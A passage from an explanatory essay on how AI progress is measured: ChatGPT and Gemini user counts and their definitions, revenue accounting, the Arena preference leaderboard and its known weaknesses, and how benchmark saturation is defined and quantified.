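The first famous user figure for ChatGPT came from analysts at the bank UBS. In early 2023, they used Similarweb's web-traffic data to estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, two months after its launch. Later that year, OpenAI itself announced 100 million weekly users. Although both figures are 100 million, the weekly audience might have quadrupled in between, because 100 million monthly users could mean as few as 25 million weekly ones.

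In *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, Willison (2025) recorded OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, comparing the 100 million users of 2023 with more than 800 million in October 2025. The later count may include more kinds of user, because ChatGPT has been open to people without an account since April 2024. Chatterji and colleagues give figures for signed-in users in the early years, more than 100 million after one year and almost 350 million after two, but their figure of 700 million for July 2025 is for all users. Some of the doubling from 350 million to 700 million therefore comes from including people without an account. They were a minority of users in the period the study covers, so they can't account for all of the increase, but they could account for a large part.

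For the later milestones, the 2025 figures come from dig.watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*, and those for February and July 2026 come from CTV News. The last figure comes from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). Dividing each increase by the time it took gives a rough growth rate.

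| Date | Weekly users announced | Average gain per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | |
| Around the start of August 2025 | 700 million | 50 million |
| Early October 2025 | 800 million | 45 million |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | 20 million |
| End of July 2026 | 1 billion | 20 million |
| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion | 100 million |

Growth slowed by more than half and then became five times as fast. Students returning to school may explain some of the jump. But the pattern would look the same if a company began counting a group it had left out, and readers can't distinguish the two explanations using the totals alone.

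OpenAI was also vague in July, when it announced that "our models" had reached more than one billion "active users". It gave no period and didn't mention ChatGPT. It probably meant weekly ChatGPT users, because three days earlier The Information had reported that ChatGPT was close to a billion of them, seven months after OpenAI's target date for reaching that number. Missing a deadline creates the kind of pressure that Goodhart's law describes, but no evidence has appeared that OpenAI loosened its definition to meet the target.

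Outside estimates provide a rough check on OpenAI's announced totals. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's app had 1 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). That makes it hard to believe that OpenAI's total is several times too high. But Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, cites an estimate of 810 million monthly users in late 2025, when OpenAI was claiming more than 800 million weekly users. If both figures were right and counted the same thing, nearly everyone who used ChatGPT in a month would have used it every week. More likely, the estimate covered fewer ways of using ChatGPT or was too low.

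### Gemini and Muse

Google counts Gemini app users by the month. 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025) gives 90 million for October 2024 and 350 million for March 2025, both from court documents, and 650 million for autumn 2025. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gives 950 million for July 2026. The app passed 1 billion in August, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, repeated the figure with its results in October.

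It is not entirely clear what "the Gemini app" includes. 9to5Google took the 650 million to cover the separate app on phones and the web, not the Gemini features in Google's other products. MENA Startup Digest's *Google’s Gemini App Surpasses 1B Monthly Active Users* supports this reading, since it lists another billion monthly users for AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of Google Search. But Gemini is also built into Android, and Google says that 63% of its users talk to it by voice. It is unclear whether someone who holds down a button and asks for a ten-minute timer counts as a user of the app. Google put its iPhone and iPad users at just over 100 million, about a tenth of the total. Much of that imbalance is expected, because Android phones far outnumber iPhones worldwide, but some of it may be because Gemini comes preinstalled on Android phones.

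Google also reported in July that Gemini's daily users had tripled in a year. Monthly users had grown only 2.7-fold in the sixteen months since March 2025. Unless the monthly total fell at some point, daily users were growing faster than monthly users, so the average user was opening Gemini on more days, which the billion-user headline doesn't show.

News reports also introduce errors. The PYMNTS headline *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads* mislabeled monthly users as downloads, though the article described them correctly. MENA Startup Digest put Gemini "on par" with ChatGPT because ChatGPT had reached 1 billion monthly users in June, but by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had nearly that many users in a single week.

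Meta's figure for Muse is a cumulative count of accounts. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. That count still includes everyone who tried the agent once and gave up, so the comparable figure for ChatGPT is its one million registered users five days after launch, not its weekly audience. To judge whether people are entrusting their email to Muse, we would need to know how many of the 10 million gave it a task in a recent week.

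### Why a share can fall while a total grows

Among seven chatbot apps, ChatGPT's share of US daily users fell from 57% to 42% in the six months to February 2026. Apptopia estimates that its worldwide share among these apps fell from 73% to 57%, while Gemini's rose by the same 16 points, from 9% to 25%. Over roughly the same months, OpenAI's count of weekly users rose from 700 million to 900 million.

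An app's share is its users divided by the total for all the apps, so it falls whenever the total grows faster than the app does. If ChatGPT had 57 million of 100 million daily users and the total doubled to 200 million, ChatGPT could grow by almost half, to 84 million, and its share would still fall to 42%. The old share divided by the new one is the factor by which the total must grow for the app's own users to stay level. ChatGPT's US daily users would have stayed level if the seven apps together had grown by 36%, and its worldwide users if they had grown by 28%.

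The total also counts some people more than once. Nolan cites Apptopia's finding that one in five AI users has several apps. If someone who opens ChatGPT every day starts opening Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share falls even though it has lost no users.

The growth of rivals is only part of the explanation. Apptopia also estimates that the ChatGPT app had lost daily users for four months running in the United States and for three worldwide. Those users don't seem to have moved to the website, since Similarweb's figures, which Nolan also cites, show that web traffic to ChatGPT fell for two months in late 2025 and was still below its October peak in January. If the outside estimates and OpenAI's count are all roughly right, more people were using ChatGPT in a given week, but the average user was visiting less often. A weekly total doesn't show that decline because it counts each user once, however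 often they visit.

When OpenAI compared ChatGPT with other AI apps in 2026, it used visits and time instead. It claimed six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. It also said that people spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in the next largest app, and four times as long as in all the others combined. The two time figures can both be exact only if people spend no time in any AI app other than the largest two.

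### One business, two revenue figures

OpenAI's revenue in 2026 shows how much a counting rule can change a reported figure. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. This kind of figure, also called annualised revenue, is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Nine days later the figure was $50 billion, though no customers had left. According to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

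Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) describes the two methods of recording revenue. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud provider, and the provider keeps $30 (an invented figure). Anthropic records $100 in revenue and a $30 expense. OpenAI, for some of its partner sales, records only the $70 it keeps. Both companies end up with $70. For OpenAI's method to explain the entire gap in its figures, its partners would have to keep about $20 billion a year of what customers pay for its models.

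The same $70 billion also circulated as a forecast. Dina (2026) notes in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* that Bloomberg reported OpenAI expected to reach that rate by the end of the year. At the end of November, OpenAI was still at about $50 billion.

Accountants choose between the methods by testing who controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. No such test exists for counting active users. A company could raise its total just as sharply by including everyone who encounters its model in a partner's software, and the change would be harder for outsiders to notice.

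*OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in December to put near-term revenue ahead of "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, which "require a second step to turn into revenue". Weekly users are an even less direct measure of what the models can do.

### What people use ChatGPT for

To find out what kinds of use the totals include, Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and took one message from each. A language model sorted the messages into categories, so no researcher had to read them. The team checked the model's labels against human judgments on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share.

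The share of ChatGPT messages related to paid work fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, but the number of work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day. The share fell because other messages grew eightfold, so the lower percentage does not mean that people were using ChatGPT less for work.

About 77% of conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or writing. Two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework the user's own text. Tutoring and teaching made up 10% of messages, and computer programming only 4.2%, compared with an estimated 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. Programming is one of the skills AI companies test most often, so most people's requests to ChatGPT have rather little to do with the areas where models are improving fastest. The study suggests that programmers may have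 moved to tools outside ChatGPT, which it doesn't cover. The study also excludes business accounts and people who opted out of having their messages used for training. Both groups probably use ChatGPT for work more than average, so the 27% figure for work use is probably too low for ChatGPT as a whole.

Newer data are mostly consistent with this. In OpenAI's figures for the second quarter of 2026, people were more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to ask ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task. Messages involving images and other media had reached 7.8% of the worldwide total. A separate paper with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and treats coursework as a separate category. Personal use made up between 55% and 64% of conversations in each country, and everything other than paid work made up roughly 80%. Much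 of the "non-work" use in those countries must therefore be studying rather than leisure.

The results also depend on whose conversations researchers can get. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compares Australian conversations from WildChat with OpenAI's worldwide data. Writing made up a similar share of work conversations in both, 38% and 40%. Outside work, 41% of the Australian conversations were self-expression, which includes small talk, personal reflection and role play, compared with 11% of OpenAI's. Australians are unlikely to differ that much from users worldwide. WildChat's users chose a third-party chatbot and agreed to publish what they typed, and such people may well use a chatbot in unusual ways.

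### Which model, and how much use

A total for ChatGPT covers people using quite different models. By the time of the 2025 study, it had run on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5, and the model a user gets can depend on their plan. The number of paying users roughly indicates how many have the fullest access. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, reports more than 100 million paying users among 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, or about 8%. In February, OpenAI had 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users, together between 6% and 7% of 900 million users. The paying share seems to be rising, but about nine in ten users still don't pay.

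Users also differ greatly in how much they do. In July 2025, 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week, an average of 26 each, but a single message a week is enough to be counted. A more popular app does not necessarily get more use from each person. Apptopia estimated that in January 2026 Claude had far fewer users than ChatGPT but the longest average time per daily user, almost 35 minutes.

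OpenAI reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The second result is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI counts every kind of task a user has ever tried, a total that cannot go down.

Chatterji and colleagues have better evidence that use has deepened. They grouped users by when they signed up and found that messages per active user had risen in every group. That average could rise just because casual users left. But the total number of messages from the first group, whose membership is fixed, fell somewhat in 2023, began to grow again in late 2024 and was higher than ever by mid-2025, which departures can't explain. They attribute the growth to better models and to users gradually discovering what the existing models could already do. Only the first is progress in capability, and the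 message counts don't separate the two.

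## Leaderboards built from users' votes

User numbers reflect a model's brand, its price and people's habits as well as its quality. A preference leaderboard ranks models by people's choices between pairs of answers. It hides which model wrote which answer, which removes much of the influence of brand, price and habit. The best-known one began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project from the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena.

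A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two models side by side, labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, they tie or both are bad. The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu explain in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026).

### From votes to ratings

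Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that suits sports teams as well as chatbots. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets out its basic assumption, which is that the chance of an option winning is proportional to its strength. If models $i$ and $j$ have strengths $s_i$ and $s_j$, then

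$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}} ,$$

where the rating $R$ is the strength on a logarithmic scale borrowed from chess. A computer searches for the ratings that make the votes people actually cast as probable as possible. A tie counts as half a win.

On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520. Under the rating formula, a 7-point gap means that voters should prefer Carbon's answer to Argon's about 51% of the time. A 100-point gap would raise that to 64%, and a 400-point gap to 91%.

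Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 500 points to every rating would not change any prediction of how users will vote. A rating therefore measures how a model's answers compare with other models' answers, but not whether its answers are good.

The formula also predicts results between models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A should beat C 76% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions for such predictions: the comparisons must be a fair sample, preferences must be consistent enough for this inference to hold, and a chain of comparisons must connect every pair of models. The second condition can fail if people prefer one model for code and another for poems.

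### Questions and standards that users choose

Arena users vote without being told which model wrote each answer, which makes it harder to vote for a model as a protest. App Store charts don't have this safeguard, and people who installed Claude in February 2026 to protest against a defence contract moved it up the chart. Some Arena users try to identify a model, for example by asking its name. Arena discards those conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Regular users may still recognise a model by its writing style.

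Unlike a benchmark, Arena lets users choose both the questions and the standard for judging answers. New questions arrive every day, so a model can't simply memorise an answer key, and there is no top score to reach. But the questions also change for reasons unrelated to the models. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons, and since May it has counted the resulting votes. These comparisons involve longer queries, harder prompts and more coding, and Arena warned that scores might shift slightly.

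Users' standards also change over time. Chen and Zheng's team examined 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The share also rose among the same voters over time, so newcomers with higher standards can't fully explain the increase, although the team identified voters by internet address, which several people may share. Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

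Arena's comparisons are better evidence of progress than users' satisfaction is. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, a gap of 220 points. Yet about a fifth of all votes were "both are bad" in both months, so the rate of dissatisfaction alone would not have shown the improvement.

### Publishing the best of many variants

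Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the site under false names and could then publish only the best one's score. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 such variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for images.

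Choosing the best score raises it even if all the variants are equally good. One roll of a die averages 3.5, but the higher of two rolls averages 4.5. Arena scores also contain luck, because each depends on a limited number of votes. Suppose a company tests $N$ identical models whose scores have independent, bell-shaped errors. The expected excess of the best score over the true rating is a known multiple of the standard error:

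| Identical variants tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess in points if scores are accurate to ±20 | Excess in points if scores are accurate to ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16 | 4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 5 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 23 | 6 |

(The ± figures are 95% intervals, so the standard error is about half of each.)

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other companies or labs ranked between them. Both scores had an interval of about ±20, so the difference is ordinary luck. Publishing only the higher score still isn't justified, because choosing the best of several scores takes advantage of that luck.

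The practical gain from selection is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in its summary of the simulation, but about 50 points from twenty in its main text. The first would require scores with a standard deviation of 65 points and the second only 27, so they can't describe the same simulation. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* called the spread arbitrary and put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. That is believable for equally good variants. Models with about 4,300 votes had intervals of ±10 in November 2026, which suggests about ±12 for 3,000 votes and, by the method in the table, a gain of 14 points.

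LMArena also pointed out that this gain shrinks as new votes come in. If a model was chosen on 3,000 votes and then collects 27,000 more, the first 3,000 are a tenth of the total, so the gain falls to a tenth of its original size.

But Meta's 27 variants presumably differed. If one is really better at winning votes, its advantage will remain however many votes it gets. LMArena considers testing variants a benefit because it helps companies find and release their best model, while Singh and colleagues consider it a way of fitting models to the site. Who is right depends on whether the answers that win votes are better.

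### Unequal access to data

Companies that run their own models also receive the prompts that Arena's visitors send to those models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of comparisons, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, took part in more than 3.3%. The site had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

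To test how much training on Arena data helps, the researchers trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of it. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that a language model, not people, judges the answers. ArenaHard scores normally follow Arena ratings very closely, but they may not for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts. The experiment shows that a developer can train a model for the kind of questions Arena users ask without improving it much in general, but it doesn't show how many rating points the model would gain.

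Many of the researchers who wrote the study worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say their experience of submitting models prompted the study. LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit variants if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI. It acknowledged showing the best models more often, to give visitors better answers.

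LMArena has since changed several rules. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to comparisons between models that appear often. In September it began marking the score of a model it had tested before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, and removing voters whose choices look arbitrary. These changes deal with luck and uneven sampling, but they don't require a company to publish the scores of the variants it rejected. That requirement was the first recommendation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, and LMArena did not take it up in its reply.

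### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. The announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), gave a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version" of the model. Meta released a different version for download.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental model. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoji. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The rules did not expressly prohibit such customisation, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. LMArena later changed its policy.

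The released version ranked 32nd when the site added it (Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*). It was a decent model for its time, and Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of 101 at release on an index that combines many benchmarks. But anyone who chose it because of the 1417 score was relying on a result from a different model.

The case is weaker evidence about why the experimental version won, because Meta may have changed more than the length and appearance of the model's answers. No one outside the company has compared two versions that differ only in those two ways.

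### Correcting for length and formatting

The suspicion that presentation wins votes is older than Llama 4. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, notes that answers with bulleted lists, and answers of certain lengths, tend to do better. Arena corrects for this by adding style to the Bradley–Terry formula. With ratings on a natural logarithmic scale, written $\beta$, and length as the only style feature, the corrected formula is

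$$\ln \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_i - \beta_j + \gamma\,(L_i - L_j) ,$$

where $P$ is the chance that model $i$ wins, $L$ is a measure of an answer's length and $\gamma$ is the effect of length, which the computer estimates from the votes together with the ratings. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins 57% of the time. Without the correction, a model that always wrote the longer answer would have a rating 49 points too high. With it, the computer attributes those wins to length. Arena uses the same method to remove an advantage it found for the answer on the left, and another for models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier part of a conversation.

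The correction can adjust for too much or too little. An answer may be longer because it covers something the other left out, and the model then loses credit for being more useful. The formula can also adjust only for features that someone has thought to measure, so a developer could still win votes through flattery or a friendly tone. The effect of style also varies with the task. In August 2025 Arena found that the effect was different for questions involving web search and went back to the uncorrected formula on that leaderboard.

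A corrected rating predicts how people would vote if both answers had the same length and formatting, which they usually don't.

### Whether voters pick the better answer

Arena says there is nothing wrong with rewarding style, since a chatbot has to communicate well. The greater worry is that a polished answer hides mistakes. In July 2026 Arena tested this by extracting more than 2 million factual claims from the answers in about 130,000 comparisons on its text leaderboard and 40,000 on its search leaderboard, then having AI agents check the claims on the web. The agents judged about 87% of the claims in the text answers to be true.

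Models that voters preferred were only slightly more accurate, and Arena calls preference and accuracy "largely orthogonal", meaning almost unrelated. Most of the top models lost points when Arena factored accuracy into the rating. Anthropic's models were generally more popular with voters, while OpenAI's newest models were more accurate.

The weak relation is partly due to how Arena measures accuracy. A model that avoids making claims does well on accuracy but badly with voters, who want an answer. A high rating is still poor evidence that a model gets its facts right, but we can't conclude from the result that voters can't recognise errors, or work out how often they choose the less accurate of two answers. Visitors can now choose a ranking that gives accuracy a weight of 25%, but it isn't the default.

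Comparisons with expert judgement are scarcer. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform's founders checked the quality of its prompts and votes, but models were much weaker then, and their mistakes were probably easier to notice. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations to AI developers, reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid voters are unreliable, and some disagreement is inevitable on matters of taste, such as which of two poems is better.

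*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) gives a more careful comparison of crowd and expert ratings, though it covers text summaries and not Arena's voters. It measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On consistency, which in this field usually means whether a summary is faithful to its source, crowd workers' agreement with experts was −0.35, while that of Gemma 3, a language model from Google, was 0.65. The crowd workers also gave much the same ratings no matter which of four qualities they were asked to judge. Arena's visitors have an easier task because they compare two answers to their own question, but they often ask because they don't know the answer.

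### The leaderboard in late 2026

Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is about one vote for every nine conversations, so the ratings come from the visitors who choose to vote, though many of the conversations were ordinary chats in which users weren't asked to vote. The text leaderboard covers 427 models and 9.2 million votes.

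*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue and that every major lab uses the leaderboard. Because Arena ranks its own customers, it has a reason to keep them happy. This is not evidence that it has altered a ranking, but it makes the published rules and data more important.

The models at the top of the text leaderboard are now close together. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, gives their scores and margins of error for late November. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,527 ± 10, and the tenth-placed model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 1,501 ± 4. That gap is larger than chance would explain, but it means users would prefer Gemini's answer only 54% of the time. The models in fifth to tenth place were within five points of one another, too close to tell apart. They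 included Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 and its Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which both scored 1,503.

More votes would separate some of these models, but slowly. Distinguishing a 51% preference from chance would take about 9,500 direct comparisons, and few people would care about so small a difference. First place is also unstable when scores are close. MIT's *Study* (2026) reports that removing a tiny fraction of the votes can change which model ranks first.

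The leading models are not necessarily equally capable. Arena describes its text leaderboard as a ranking for "everyday chat", and perhaps most everyday questions no longer need the best model. On its leaderboard for building websites, Fable 5.2 was first, 81 points ahead of the tenth-place model, which corresponds to users preferring it by 61 to 39. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was seventh there but not among the top fifteen for text. On the leaderboard for agents, which uses signs such as whether people download the resulting files or have to correct the model, Fable 5.2 scored 27% and the runner-up 19%. IT之家 warns that scores on different leaderboards aren't comparable, but each leaderboard can show whether its own top models are close.

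A high text rating is therefore evidence of what these voters prefer on these prompts. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead means that Arena's voters, asking their usual questions without knowing which model is which, somewhat prefer its answers after the formula adjusts for style. A company could reasonably use that to choose a chatbot for the general public, if its customers resemble those voters. To choose a model for checking contracts, it would also need evidence that the voters can recognise a correct answer about a contract. Arena's own fact-checking found that models were least accurate on legal and government questions.

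## How benchmarks saturate and how saturation is measured

Unlike an Arena rating, most benchmark scores have a maximum, which a model reaches by answering every question correctly. A benchmark becomes saturated when AI improves so much that the best models score too close to the maximum, and to one another, for the benchmark to show which is better. ImageNet took more than a decade to saturate, while scores on some recent benchmarks have gone from very low to nearly perfect in about a year.

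### From release to near-perfect scores

MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from philosophy to engineering, appeared in September 2020. Random guessing scores about 25%, and OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%. CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists 67.5% for Chinchilla in March 2022 and 86.4% for GPT-4 a year later. GPT-4's score was close to the 89.8% that MMLU's designers had estimated for human experts, as quoted in Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*. The highest score on CodeSOTA's list is 92.4%, for GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The scores may not all have been measured the same way, since several stronger, later models have lower scores than the 90% listed for Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023.

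The best score on MMLU rose by 42.5 points in two and a half years, then by 6 points in the next three. Models still improved greatly in those three years, so the slowdown reflects the limits of MMLU rather than slower progress in AI. Near the top of the scale, error rates are more useful to compare. GPT-4 got 13.6% of the questions wrong and GPT-5.2 got 7.6% wrong, a little over half as many. This comparison is also limited, because some of the remaining "mistakes" are errors in the answer key.

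MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, followed in 2024 and lasted about two years. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, no longer runs the benchmark on new releases, so its *MMLU Pro* leaderboard is now an archive. On 1 September 2026, the top three models on it had scores of 92.38%, 91.59% and 91.50%.

Researchers had noticed the pattern well before that. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) describes how the team behind the AI Index, an annual report on the field, reviewed some 50 benchmarks and found minimal progress on most of them. The best accuracy on ImageNet was 91% in 2021 and only 0.1 percentage points higher in 2022. In 2022, Ott and colleagues published an early map of how benchmarks appear and saturate across AI research, which showed that saturation was common but didn't include a numerical test for it or analyse its causes. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar,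 Reuel and colleagues, 2026) aimed to provide such a test and explain why benchmarks saturate.

The table shows how much scores have changed on four other benchmarks. MATH consists of competition problems and GPQA Diamond of graduate-level science questions. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from experts in many subjects, and Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The early GPQA score and both MATH scores come from Akhtar and colleagues, though the later MATH score is for MATH-500, a selection of 500 questions. The early score for Humanity's Last Exam comes from Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, and the early score for FrontierMath comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The September 2026 scores come from the results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

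| Benchmark | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% (GPT-2, March 2021) | 99.2% (o3, 2025) |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% (GPT-4, November 2023) | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.3% (o1, January 2025) | 65.0% with tools (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Under 10% (Claude Opus 4.5, early 2026) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

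Humanity's Last Exam introduced a benchmark meant to be extremely difficult for AI, but said that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. This was only slightly optimistic, since Live Science gives a best score of 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields.

Progress on the exam has since slowed. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* covers systems that can use tools such as web search. It lists Claude Mythos Preview at 64.7% in April 2026, Claude Fable 5 at 64.5% in June and Fable 5.1 at 65.0% in September. The best score rose by 0.3 points in those five months. Scores also depend a lot on the set-up. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a results page from an independent testing company, had Fable 5 in first place in August with only 55.5%.

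FrontierMath went from low scores to near saturation within 2026. Opus 4.5 scored under 10%, though this was not necessarily the best score at the time. GPT-5.5 then reached about 75%, Fable 5 scored 13 points higher than that, and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every problem.

When models score near the top of a benchmark, very few questions separate them. On the MATH-500 leaderboard that Akhtar and colleagues used, o3 ranked first with 99.2% and Claude Opus 4 ranked fifth with 98.2%, which means that o3 missed four of the 500 questions and Opus 4 missed nine. The other 490 or so questions cost money to run but do not affect the ranking.

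### Saturation, stagnation and a looser use of the word

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and the best score is approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated, and a better model could still score higher on it.

The first version of ARC-AGI, a 2019 set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples, stagnated and later saturated. Akhtar and Reuel use it as their example of stagnation in their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives, as happened here with reasoning models. By September 2026 the benchmark was saturated, with five models in OpenAI's table scoring between 97.5% and 98.5%.

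This definition depends on whether the top scores have bunched together, and it leaves out human performance. A benchmark can keep separating models after one of them beats the human score, though people often treat it as finished at that point. Stanford HAI gives the example of a benchmark of questions about images, on which the best model scored 84.3% and people scored about 80%, leaving plenty of room for improvement. Human scores are also often missing, or come from studies that measured them in different ways. There is also no particular score at which saturation begins, as *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of evaluation and safety research, points out.

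Companies use the word more loosely. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the same series, with a score of 99.9%. The next two models in its table score 30.2% and 7.8%. By Akhtar and colleagues' definition, the benchmark is very far from saturated, because the scores clearly show which model is best. OpenAI means that Astra's successor has no room left to improve on this benchmark, so the benchmark can't show whether that successor is better. Buyers can still use it to choose among today's models, and it can still measure how fast other models catch up.

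Humanity's Last Exam is harder to classify as saturated or stagnant. The best scores with tools have hardly moved since April and are far below 100%, which looks like stagnation. But no model can score much above the share of the answer key that is correct, and if that share were around 70%, the exam would be close to saturated. Telling the two apart requires an estimate of this ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues concede that reliable estimates of ceilings, and of the noise in scores, are rare, so in practice the distinction is often hard to make.

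### The saturation index

To compare benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues turn the definition into a number between 0 and 1. It starts from the gap between the best score, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$, both written as fractions. Because a small gap may be luck, they divide it by its standard error, roughly the size of gap that the choice of questions alone would typically produce:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}} , \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{0.5} , \qquad S = e^{-R^2} .$$

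If the first and fifth models have the same score, $R$ is 0 and $S$ is 1. As the gap grows compared with the noise, $S$ falls quickly towards 0.

Akhtar and colleagues set the effective test size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, to the square root of the number of questions, $n$, where the usual formula would use $n$ itself. A test with 10,000 questions therefore counts as if it had 100. They do this to keep the index from depending too strongly on test size.

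Suppose that the best model gets 93% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth gets 90%. Then

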